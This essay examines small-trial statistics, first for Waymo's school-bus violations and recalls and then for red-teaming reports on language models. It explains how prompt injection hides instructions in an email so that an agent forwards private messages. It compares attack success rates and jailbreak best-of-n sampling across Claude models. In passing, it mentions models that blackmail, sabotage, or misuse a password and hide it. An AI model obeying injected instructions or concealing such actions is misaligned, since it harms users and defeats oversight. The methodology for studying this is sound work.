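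On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on the 10th. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

The violations continued. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists videos from 11, 12 and 19 December and a citation on 12 January 2026, which brought the total to 24. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own investigation on 23 January, and its preliminary findings include another incident on 14 January.

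On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether Waymo's fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

### What shows a pattern

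The district needed only the failures to show that Waymo's cars had a recurring problem with school buses. A single failure on video could have been a freak event, but not nineteen in three months, all at stopped buses in the same school district.

The number of violations found depends heavily on how hard people look, though. The district's count rose from zero to 19 because staff watched recordings, not because the cars got worse. Sources also disagree about the totals. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives six violations in Atlanta, while Education Week (2026) gives nine since May 2025. NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from Austin. This hardly affects the case for a pattern, but using different sources for the counts before and after the fix would badly distort a comparison of the rates.

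### What shows a common cause

Engineers need more than the similarity of nineteen videos to show that one fault caused all the failures. They need a mechanism that explains the behaviour, and evidence that the failures appear and disappear with it.

Waymo identified such a mechanism. Its cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The feature for giving way had existed before, but Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour appeared only with the new release. The fix stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the bus's way over staying stopped. Because every car ran the same software, Waymo put the share of affected vehicles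 at 100%. With a mechanical defect, investigators would also have had to identify which cars contained the faulty part.

This explanation covers only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations had another cause or no identified cause. Some of those seven may have happened before the new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

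The incident on 12 January points to a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The repair described in the recall would probably not have prevented this, because the car moved off after a wrong answer, not because its software determined that it was blocking the bus.

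The car's question suggests that it was uncertain about the lights. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told senators that the company was collecting data with the district on "different lighting patterns" (Medill on the Hill, 2026). The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published preliminary findings in March, and was still investigating in November. If the violations had more than one cause, a repair could completely remove one while the district's cameras kept recording violations that looked the same.

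### What shows a high rate

Judging how often the cars failed requires a count of all their encounters with stopped buses, including those in which the car waited properly. Nobody has published that count. Bus cameras record the vehicles that pass, so citation counts leave out those that stop. Waymo is in the best position to supply the number because its cars record their trips.

The missing count matters most for Waymo's claim that the November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The recall filing mentions that Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses, but gives no figures. The comparisons with human drivers that Peña (2026) gave the Senate in *Written Testimony* concern crashes and insurance claims. Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured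 pedestrians, which is impressive but doesn't measure how often they pass a stopped bus.

The district's figures at least show what the claim would require. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that drivers of all kinds illegally pass the district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would account for 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.8% of the total. Its cars were therefore better than average before the fix only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. After the fix, the district recorded four violations in the 19 school days up to 19 December, and at that rate the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

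Human drivers sometimes set a low standard. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But that encounter became known because a Waymo car failed in it, so it is not a fair sample of either human drivers or Waymo cars.

### Counting incidents before and after the fix

Investigators can test a fix without knowing the number of encounters, provided that number stays about the same. If incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

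e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

and the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ). For μ = 3 this is 5%, which is the rule of three again. At 1.5 incidents a week, two weeks without an incident would therefore be fairly good evidence that something had improved.

| School weeks without an incident | Expected at the old rate | Chance of none if nothing improved | Chance of none if the rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 22% | 47% |
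| 2 | 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 8 | 12 | 0.0006% | 0.2% |

Two weeks without an incident can rule out a useless fix, but a fix that prevented only half the incidents would still produce that result more than a fifth of the time.

The five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November are weak evidence about the finished fix. Waymo was still installing it until 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, so the cars involved may have been running the old software. A test of the fix should start on 18 November.

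Someone who checked on 30 November would have found 13 days without a violation, but this was almost no evidence that the fix had worked if the schools were closed all week for Thanksgiving on 27 November. The buses would then have run on only four days since the fix. The old rate was 19 violations in about 64 school days, or 0.3 a day, so the expected number in four days was 1.2 and the chance of none was 30%. Counting all 13 calendar days instead gives 2.8 expected violations and only a 6% chance of none, which makes the result look fairly promising.

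| Period | School days | Expected at the old rate | Recorded | Chance of so few if nothing improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 November 2025 | 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 30% |
| 18 November–19 December 2025 | 19 | 5.7 | 4 | 33% |
| April–early November 2026 | about 100 | 30 | 0, according to Waymo | less than one in a trillion |

There had been four violations by 19 December, compared with an expected 5.7. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large a third of the time. Particle.news reports that the fix was complete on 11 December, though this may refer to a further update. From 12 December, there were two violations in six school days, compared with an expected 1.8.

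These figures assume that Waymo had as many cars near school buses after the fix as before, but its fleet was growing. NHTSA put the national fleet at about 2,000 vehicles in October 2025, and the December recall covered 3,067. The number in Austin may have changed differently. If the Austin fleet had grown by half, the old software would have been expected to produce about 8.6 violations by 19 December, with a 7% chance of four or fewer. The four violations would then suggest that the fix had helped.

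A change in exposure can also make a useless fix look effective. If Waymo had kept its cars off the road during school runs, as the district demanded, violations would have dropped to almost none whether or not the software fix worked.

Incidents may also come in clusters, for example when one awkward bus stop causes incidents on two consecutive days. If violations always came in pairs, 1.5 violations a week would mean only 0.75 pairs a week, and investigators would need four weeks without a violation instead of two.

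### Testing one cause at a time

The overall count can stay high even when a repair has worked, so investigators should also count the violations due to the repaired fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to that fault in about 45 school days between mid-September and 14 November, or 0.27 a day. When the company filed the recall on 10 December, 12 school days had passed since the fix. At the old rate, 3.2 more such citations would have been expected in that time. Waymo reported none, and the chance of that without any improvement is about 4%.

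This is some evidence that the November update worked as designed, while other causes kept producing violations. However, Waymo classified the incidents itself and knew which ones came after the fix. Its review may also have stopped on 2 December, when its safety board met. In that case only six school days count, and the chance rises to 20%. The evidence would be more convincing if engineers classified the incidents from the cars' logs without knowing their dates.

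### The quiet period since March

Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no citations for passing school buses since March. That period included about 20 school weeks, in which the old rate would have produced about 30 violations. If the claim is accurate and Austin's cameras were operating as before, the rate has clearly fallen. By the rule of three, it is probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. We cannot tell from the count which update was responsible. Citations also depend on a camera and someone to review the footage, so in a city without such a programme, a lack of citations is weak evidence that the cars are stopping for school buses.

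NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix does not contradict this. Roughly 35 school weeks passed between the fix and the recall query, compared with 13 between the start of term and the fix. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 25 after it, for example, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. The later incidents may also have been concentrated in the winter. They do show that the November update did not end the problem, and NHTSA opened its query to find out why.

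### How much testing should follow a repair

In early December 2025, the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test. Even a perfect result in so short a test would have been weak evidence, and a parking lot may lack the traffic that led to the software's errors.

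*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) works out how long a failure-free test should be after an earlier test has ended in a failure and a repair. Its example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, tested on simulated demands to shut the reactor down. Starting from a uniform prior, the testers needed 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the system failed on fewer than one demand in a thousand.

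If the system fails during the test, engineers repair it, and one proposal was to make it pass the same test again. That would ignore the earlier successes and also the failure, even though an early failure is a sign of poor quality. Littlewood and Wright therefore included both the successes and the failure in the calculation. With one failure, the system needs 6,635 demands in total.

They preferred a stricter rule, which sets a target for future performance instead of a limit on the failure rate. One version requires a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. It also starts with a test of 4,602 demands, but one failure raises the total to 9,229.

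| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands to limit the failure rate | Further clean demands to meet the performance target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the rule in the middle column, a failure near the end of the test makes the next one shorter than the first. Under the stricter rule, the next test is always longer. The reason is easiest to see for a system that runs continuously. After t₀ hours of testing with j failures, its chance of surviving another t hours is

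(t₀ / (t₀ + t))^(j + 1).

With no failures, this is the formula Littlewood and Strigini used. Each failure multiplies the chance by the same fraction again, and offsetting that takes roughly another full test.

Even the milder rule is demanding when applied to Waymo. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that violations in Austin had fallen below 0.15 a week would need 20 school weeks if none occurred after the fix. The district and the NTSB recorded six between 1 December and 14 January, which raises the total to 79 school weeks, more than two school years. If the count starts after the last citation in March, it reaches 20 weeks without violations by November 2026, just enough to meet the target.

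The 79 weeks are probably too strict, because they don't account for any benefit from repairs, and Waymo reports making significant improvements. Littlewood and Wright argue that this strictness is justified for a reactor because nobody knows how much a removed fault contributed to the failure rate, and it may have been very little. The 20 weeks are too generous, because counting from the last failure guarantees a record without failures. A regulator could avoid both problems by starting the clock at a named software release and fixing the length of the test before seeing any results. Still, neither of Littlewood and Wright's rules accounts for a repair that makes the system worse, as they acknowledge.

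### Closed freeways

Waymo's trouble with roadworks followed a similar course. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and paused its freeway service after more than a dozen incidents in which cars entered closed construction zones on freeways (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026; TechSpot, *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*, 2026). In November, California banned its cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then announced two more recalls on 20 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

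Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that one of the new recalls came after cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and that Waymo had no final fix when it filed. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. In the school-bus fault, a car also stopped and then moved off too soon, but this similarity alone is no evidence of a shared cause.

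To judge the June update, investigators would need to know how many of the 11 entries came after it and how many closures the cars met before and after. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now. This protects road workers, but no entries are expected while the cars are away, so months without an incident will provide no evidence about the software. The Poisson test can begin only when the cars return, and it should count incidents per closure encountered, because the amount of roadworks changes with the season.

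## How to read the failure rates in red-teaming reports

Red-teamers search for inputs that make a system misbehave, whereas Waymo's violations came to light because its cars happened to meet school buses. Red-teamers also usually change their approach when an attempt fails. If they report that 8% of their attacks succeeded, the figure depends on their skill and persistence as well as on the system, so better attackers would have got a higher figure from the same system.

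The share of red-team attacks that succeed is not an estimate of P, the overall failure rate. Red-teamers usually can't correct it with importance weights, because they don't know how often each attack will occur in use. An attack that nobody uses today may be common next week if someone publishes it.

### A better attacker on the same scenarios

Much red-teaming of agents now concerns prompt injection, also called agent hijacking. An attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read during a task, such as an email. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instruction and may obey it, for example by forwarding private messages to the attacker.

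Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) shows how much a failure rate depends on the attacker. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. It then ran the attacker against newer models on the same scenarios, making 200 attempts at each. Later it built a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

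| Model, with no extra safeguards against prompt injection | Attempts that succeeded, first attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

The scenarios were the same in both columns, yet the rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.7% with the first attacker to 90.9% with the stronger one. The ranking of the models changed too, with Opus 5 doing better than both Fable models against the first attacker and worse than both against the stronger one. Anthropic calls the second test a stress test that favors the attacker much more than real conditions do, because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts. That is a good reason to be cautious about the absolute rates, but it doesn't explain the difference between the columns, because the first attacker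 had the same two advantages.

It can also be unclear which system a failure rate describes. Anthropic's products pass some requests to an older model when a classifier flags them as possibly dangerous. In the first test, the older Claude Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to requests addressed to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack succeeded on any of them. With the stronger attacker it answered 2,826, again without a successful attack. The rule of three would give upper bounds of 0.8% and 0.1%, but these requests came from at most 40 scenarios, and the classifier had already removed the ones it flagged. The 56.9% is a reasonable measure of the combination that customers use in that setting, but it gives almost no evidence about how Fable 5.1 would do alone.

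### Three quantities with the same name

Red-teamers use "attack success rate" for at least three quantities. To distinguish them, we use "target" to mean a harmful request or a scenario in which someone tries to hijack an agent.

Suppose testers try three attack methods ten times each on every one of 100 targets, for a total of 3,000 attempts. Sixty attempts succeed. The best single method breaks 15 targets at least once, and the three methods together break 30.

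| What the testers count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 2% |
| Share of targets that the best single method breaks within ten attempts | 15% |
| Share of targets that at least one of the three methods breaks | 30% |

All three figures correctly describe the same data. The rate per attempt doesn't systematically rise or fall as testers make more attempts of the same kind. The other two can rise but never fall, because a target that has been broken once still counts as broken when later attempts fail, so they mean little unless the report also gives the number of attempts and methods.

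Whether failures are counted per attempt or per scenario can change which model looks safer. In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five times against Opus 5, always in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower failure rate per attempt, but Opus 5 failed in fewer scenarios. With so few successes, neither comparison is good evidence that one model is safer.

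A safeguard can also look useless under one measure and valuable under another. When Anthropic added a filter that checks what the agent reads for hidden instructions, the stronger coding attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 fell from 90.9% to 18.2%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The filter would therefore help a lot against an attacker with a single try but make little difference against one with 200.

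### Success over k attempts

If an attack on one target succeeds with probability p on every attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% in 25 attempts and 87% in 100. But reports usually give an average over many targets, and this calculation is wrong unless all the targets are equally vulnerable. The three systems below all have a rate of 2% per attempt.

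| Attempts per target | Every target at 2% | Half the targets at 4%, half at zero | One target in 50 at 100%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 25 | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 2% |

The last column corresponds to system B, where more attempts don't break any more targets. For a given average success rate, the share of targets broken rises fastest when all targets are equally vulnerable, so the formula gives an upper limit for repeats of a fixed attack. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt can exceed that limit.

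Gray Swan's first coding attacker succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5. If the 40 scenarios had been equally hard, 200 attempts at each should have broken practically all of them, but the attacker broke 27. Against Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, which should have broken 18 equally hard scenarios, but it broke seven. In both cases, the successes were concentrated in some scenarios.

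A January 2025 test by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the same pattern. The agent tested ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, the chance of one failing 25 times in a row would be about one in a billion. Yet 20% failed all 25 times, so most of those attacks must have had little or no chance of success.

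The model is long out of date, but reports still give results for several values of k. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* does so for an earlier Claude model, and Anthropic's September card does so for three newer models, using a benchmark with 37 scenarios.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
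| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.0% |

The two generations faced different attacks, so the table does not measure progress between them. For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at ten attempts but predicts far too high a rate at a hundred. By then the attacker had broken most of the vulnerable targets and was making further attempts on the resistant ones. Fable 5.1 seems to match the formula, but five successful attacks in 7,124 runs are too few to show whether its failures cluster.

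The type of task can affect the failure rate even more than the number of attempts does, so a single rate averaged over different settings can misrepresent each of them. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that one attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Against an agent that used a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts, and in 78.6% of cases it had succeeded at least once by the 200th attempt.

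### Who gets to try again

CAISI argues that rates over many attempts are more realistic wherever an attacker can easily try repeatedly. For example, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that read it had an independent 0.07% chance of obeying, the chance of at least one success would be 50%. That is the relevant figure for the company that runs all thousand agents, though each customer's own risk would still be only 0.07%.

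Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and that real attackers seldom know exactly how the target system is set up. An attacker whose account is blocked after three failed attempts never makes a hundredth. The right number of attempts to measure, k, therefore depends on the product, and publishing the system's failure rate for several values of k lets readers choose.

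When a model is attacked enough times, knowing that at least one attack succeeded reveals little about how vulnerable it is. CAISI helped to analyse a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model. With roughly 19,000 attempts per model, there would be an 85% chance of at least one success even if only one attempt in 10,000 worked. The competition produced valuable examples of attacks, but the successes against all 13 models do not mean that the models were similarly vulnerable.

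### When two rates cannot be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. The researchers liken violating the first condition to running a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that a larger trial would not fix.

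A study of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, reported that a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The researchers generated one answer per request with the established method but 392 with the new one, using 49 different sampling settings. They then picked the most promising of the 392 and checked whether it was harmful. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. The study's figures therefore cannot show that the new method was better, although it may have been.

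Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 100 harmful requests and 49 answers per request under each setting. The success rate for single answers stayed at around 20% under most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with the temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on a single try but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. If a request's chance of success on one try rises from zero to 2%, the average barely changes, but an attacker with 49 tries now has a 63% chance of succeeding. Much of the apparent weakness under particular settings came from the number of tries.

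Repeating a request unchanged can also work nearly as well as an elaborate attack. An earlier study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries, but sent each unmodified request only once as a baseline. On one Llama 2 model, the best method reached 88%, most of the others scored below 60%, and the baseline scored 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries as well, at a high temperature, they succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge model, so the five-point gap from the best method means little. These models are old, and plain repetition may work much less well on current ones, but extra tries can raise the chance of at least one success on any model that samples its answers. A new attack should therefore have to beat the same number of plain repeats.

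The second condition fails when the test includes requests the model is allowed to answer, because answering them is not a failure, however often the model does it. The same comparison of 17 methods reported success rates above 80% for political requests on two OpenAI models, despite the company's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

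Grading errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge grades about 80% of the answers from each correctly. But the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because most of the judge's errors on the first are missed harmful answers and most of its errors on the second are false alarms. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in its errors.

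A comparison is also unfair if the attacks were chosen because they worked on one of the models. Suppose a tenth of all known attacks always work on model A, a tenth always work on model B, and the two sets overlap only by chance. The models are equally vulnerable, but if testers build a benchmark from the attacks that worked on A, A fails on all of them and B on about a tenth. The benchmark in the September card draws on 1,804 attacks from public competitions, and Gray Swan favoured those that worked on several models. Models that competitors had attacked directly still tend to do worse, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not in the competitions. The published rates therefore describe attacks made for other models, whereas a determined attacker would tailor attacks to the target model.

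### The most striking transcript

Red-teamers often read thousands of transcripts and publish the worst. One transcript can prove that a behaviour is possible, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism. But attaching a failure rate to the example is misleading, because the testers picked it for being extreme.

Suppose testers write 200 prompts and run each five times, and every prompt has a 20% chance of producing a failure on each run. There is a 74% chance that at least one prompt fails four or five times. If the testers publish that prompt with its original results, readers will see a failure rate of 80% or more when the true rate is 20%. Leaving out the first failure, as in the Austin case, is not enough to correct this, because the testers chose the prompt based on all five runs.

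The remedy is to choose the prompt, set the old runs aside and test it again. Before the new runs, the testers decide how many repeats to make, write the variants and define a failure. If they make ten repeats, a prompt with a true failure rate of 20% will fail eight or more times in about one series out of 13,000, so eight failures would be strong evidence of a high p(x) for that prompt. To learn whether the failure extends beyond that prompt, they might also run ten variants twice each.

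Fixing the definition of failure matters because striking transcripts usually combine several unlikely events. An agent might find a password, use it without permission and then hide what it did. If testers repeat the test and count a failure whenever the agent merely looks at the password, they may report that the behaviour "recurred in nine of ten runs" even though the agent never hid anything again. They could report each step separately if they name the steps beforehand.

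CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of simulated office tasks, then measured them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest older one. Because the institutes had not used the held-back tasks to develop the attack, the 81% is good evidence that it works on other tasks of that kind. It also worked in three other simulated settings, including banking and travel. Gray Swan's coding attacker, by contrast, trained and tested on the same 40 scenarios, so its 90.9% success rate may be much higher than it would achieve on new ones.

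### Betting against the system

Starting again with fresh runs is expensive when an expert must grade every answer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to draw conclusions during the search. The auditor may choose each test based on all earlier results and stop at any time, which an ordinary significance test does not allow.

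The method tests whether the system has a failure mode, which the paper defines as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use (5% in the paper's experiments) and on which the system scores below a set threshold. It cannot estimate an average failure rate, because the auditor looks for hard cases.

The audit tests two opposing null hypotheses. Under the model's null, there is no failure mode. Under the auditor's null, the auditor's strategy will find one within m tests and from then on choose only groups that score below the threshold. If the evidence refutes the model's null, the system has a failure mode. If it refutes the auditor's null, the system has passed this particular audit.

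The evidence takes the form of a bet. Suppose the system is supposed to pass at least 80% of runs in every group. The auditor starts with a score of 1, names a group in which the pass rate might be only 50%, and draws a case at random from it. A failure multiplies the score by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a pass multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the true pass rate is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is

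0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the pass rate is higher, the auditor loses on average. When the system has no failure mode, therefore, no choice of groups gives the auditor an advantage, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit covers the whole sequence of tests, which is why the auditor can look after every result and stop as soon as the score gets there. Statisticians call such a score an e-value. The calculation resembles Wald's sequential test, but the auditor can switch to a different group before every bet.

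| Failures in 20 tests | Score after the 20 tests |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 22 |
| 11 | 347 |

Nine failures in 20 tests are therefore enough to conclude that a failure mode exists, and four failures in a row at the start would also be enough. An auditor who bets on the right group needs few tests because that group's failure rate is far above the permitted 20%. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with science questions in which they had made the system worse at chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was typically needed 15 to 25 tests, and auditors who had to find it first needed more.

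Early losses are a problem for those auditors, since several passes in a healthy group shrink the score before the search reaches a weak one. The paper's most successful version spreads its stake over different possible starting points, so part of it is left when the auditor finds a weak group. It also adjusts the failure rate it bets on as results come in.

The researchers also tried the method on a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, so a test of the average would have passed it. But agreement within the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned from the text to concentrate on the ones with low agreement.

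A positive result shows that some failure mode exists, but it doesn't necessarily identify the group of cases affected or that group's failure rate. The method also requires the auditor to draw cases at random from a group that makes up a real share of use. A prompt that a red-teamer has polished for a week doesn't meet this requirement, because it is a single input that ordinary users may never send. The method therefore suits audits of ordinary reliability better than tests against attackers.

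### What it means to pass an audit

To show that the system has passed, the auditor bets in the other direction, on a pass rate of 95% against a threshold of 80%. Each pass then multiplies a second score by about 1.19, and each failure divides it by 4. It takes eighteen straight passes to reach 20. This score starts only when the auditor has used up the budget of m tests, because until then the auditor may still find a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do usefully better before that point. With a budget of 50, the audit takes at least 67 tests.

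The two null hypotheses can both be false. If the system has a failure mode that the auditor's strategy never finds, the evidence will correctly refute the claim that the auditor would succeed, and the system will pass. Suppose a system passes 40% of runs in a group that makes up 5% of use, and 90% of runs elsewhere. An auditor who draws every case at random from ordinary use will see a pass rate of 87.5%, well above 80%, and will pass the system without making any statistical error.

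In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness. The paper proves that a pass certifies a system only if the auditor's strategy is sure to find a failure mode eventually when one exists, and then only as the budget grows without limit. No real audit meets that standard, so how informative a pass is depends on how good the auditor is. One way to judge an auditor is to plant a known weakness in a copy of the system and see whether the audit finds it.

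### When is a finding reproducible?

Developers also pay outsiders for findings, and must specify how reliably a failure has to recur to qualify. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bug bounty that requires prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, or make it leak the user's data, to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for some of them. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that issues must be "consistently reproducible", which for hijacking presumably means the same 50%.

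Anthropic accepts reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through the bounty platform HackerOne and has proposed a framework for ranking jailbreaks by severity. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor bad behaviour, while others unlock a wide range of harmful output. Severity is separate from reproducibility, and a developer needs to know both to decide what to repair first.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of runs, which affects how often a finding would recur in at least half of the runs, as the table shows.

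| True success rate of the attack | Meets the threshold in 5 runs | Meets it in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |

To show with 95% confidence that an attack works more than half the time, a researcher needs five successes in five runs, or at least 15 in 20. The researcher should settle on the attack before doing those runs, for the same reason that applies to striking transcripts.

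A threshold of 50% is sensible for sorting reports, because engineers need only a few runs to reproduce a failure that happens at least half the time and to check a fix. It is unsuitable as a safety standard, because an attack that works 1% of the time would fall below it but would still hijack about ten agents if sent to a thousand. A fall in the number of accepted reports could mean that attacks have become rarer, or only that they now succeed less than half the time.

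### What to look for in a report

Seven facts let a reader work out what a published failure rate means. The right-hand column imagines how a report might state them.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempts made | "Four people and one automated attacker made 6,000 attempts over two weeks." |
| Inputs tried | "We chose 150 scenarios before testing. At least one attempt succeeded in 22 of them." |
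| Repeats | "After choosing the case described here, we ran it 20 more times. It failed 7 times." |
| Variants | "We wrote ten variants before running any of them and ran each twice. Three of the 20 runs failed." |
| Grading | "A judge model graded every run. Two people regraded all failures and 200 passes without seeing its verdicts." |
| Model version | The exact version, settings and safeguards, and the share of requests that another model answered |
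| Stopping rule | "We had planned 6,000 attempts and stopped there." |

A reader can calculate from the example's repeats that the chosen case fails at least 18% of the time, with 95% confidence. The variants suggest that the failure also occurs with other wordings, but less often. The 22 scenarios out of 150 reflect what this team could do with an average of 40 attempts per scenario. None of these figures measures how often ordinary users will encounter the failure.

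The settings used in a test matter as much as the model's version number. Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some results in earlier system cards as "without thinking" when the model could reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. Rates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 ten weeks after the September card, and the new card has its own section on prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that card.

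Readers often cannot recover details that a report leaves out. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies define their success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Correcting a comparison afterwards usually requires a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the data others had kept were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

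## Small-trial evidence in published claims about model misbehaviour

Published reports describe AI models that blackmail people, cheat on tasks, sabotage their users' work or break into real computer systems. Such reports can support four kinds of claim. An existence claim is that a model has done something at least once. A repeatability claim, which concerns p(x), is that the model does it often when testers rerun the same input. A breadth claim is that the behaviour appears across many different inputs. The fourth kind is about ordinary use and concerns P. Readers often treat evidence for one of the first two as evidence for the fourth.

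Developers' own claims about safety need the same care. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a set of tests someone built.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

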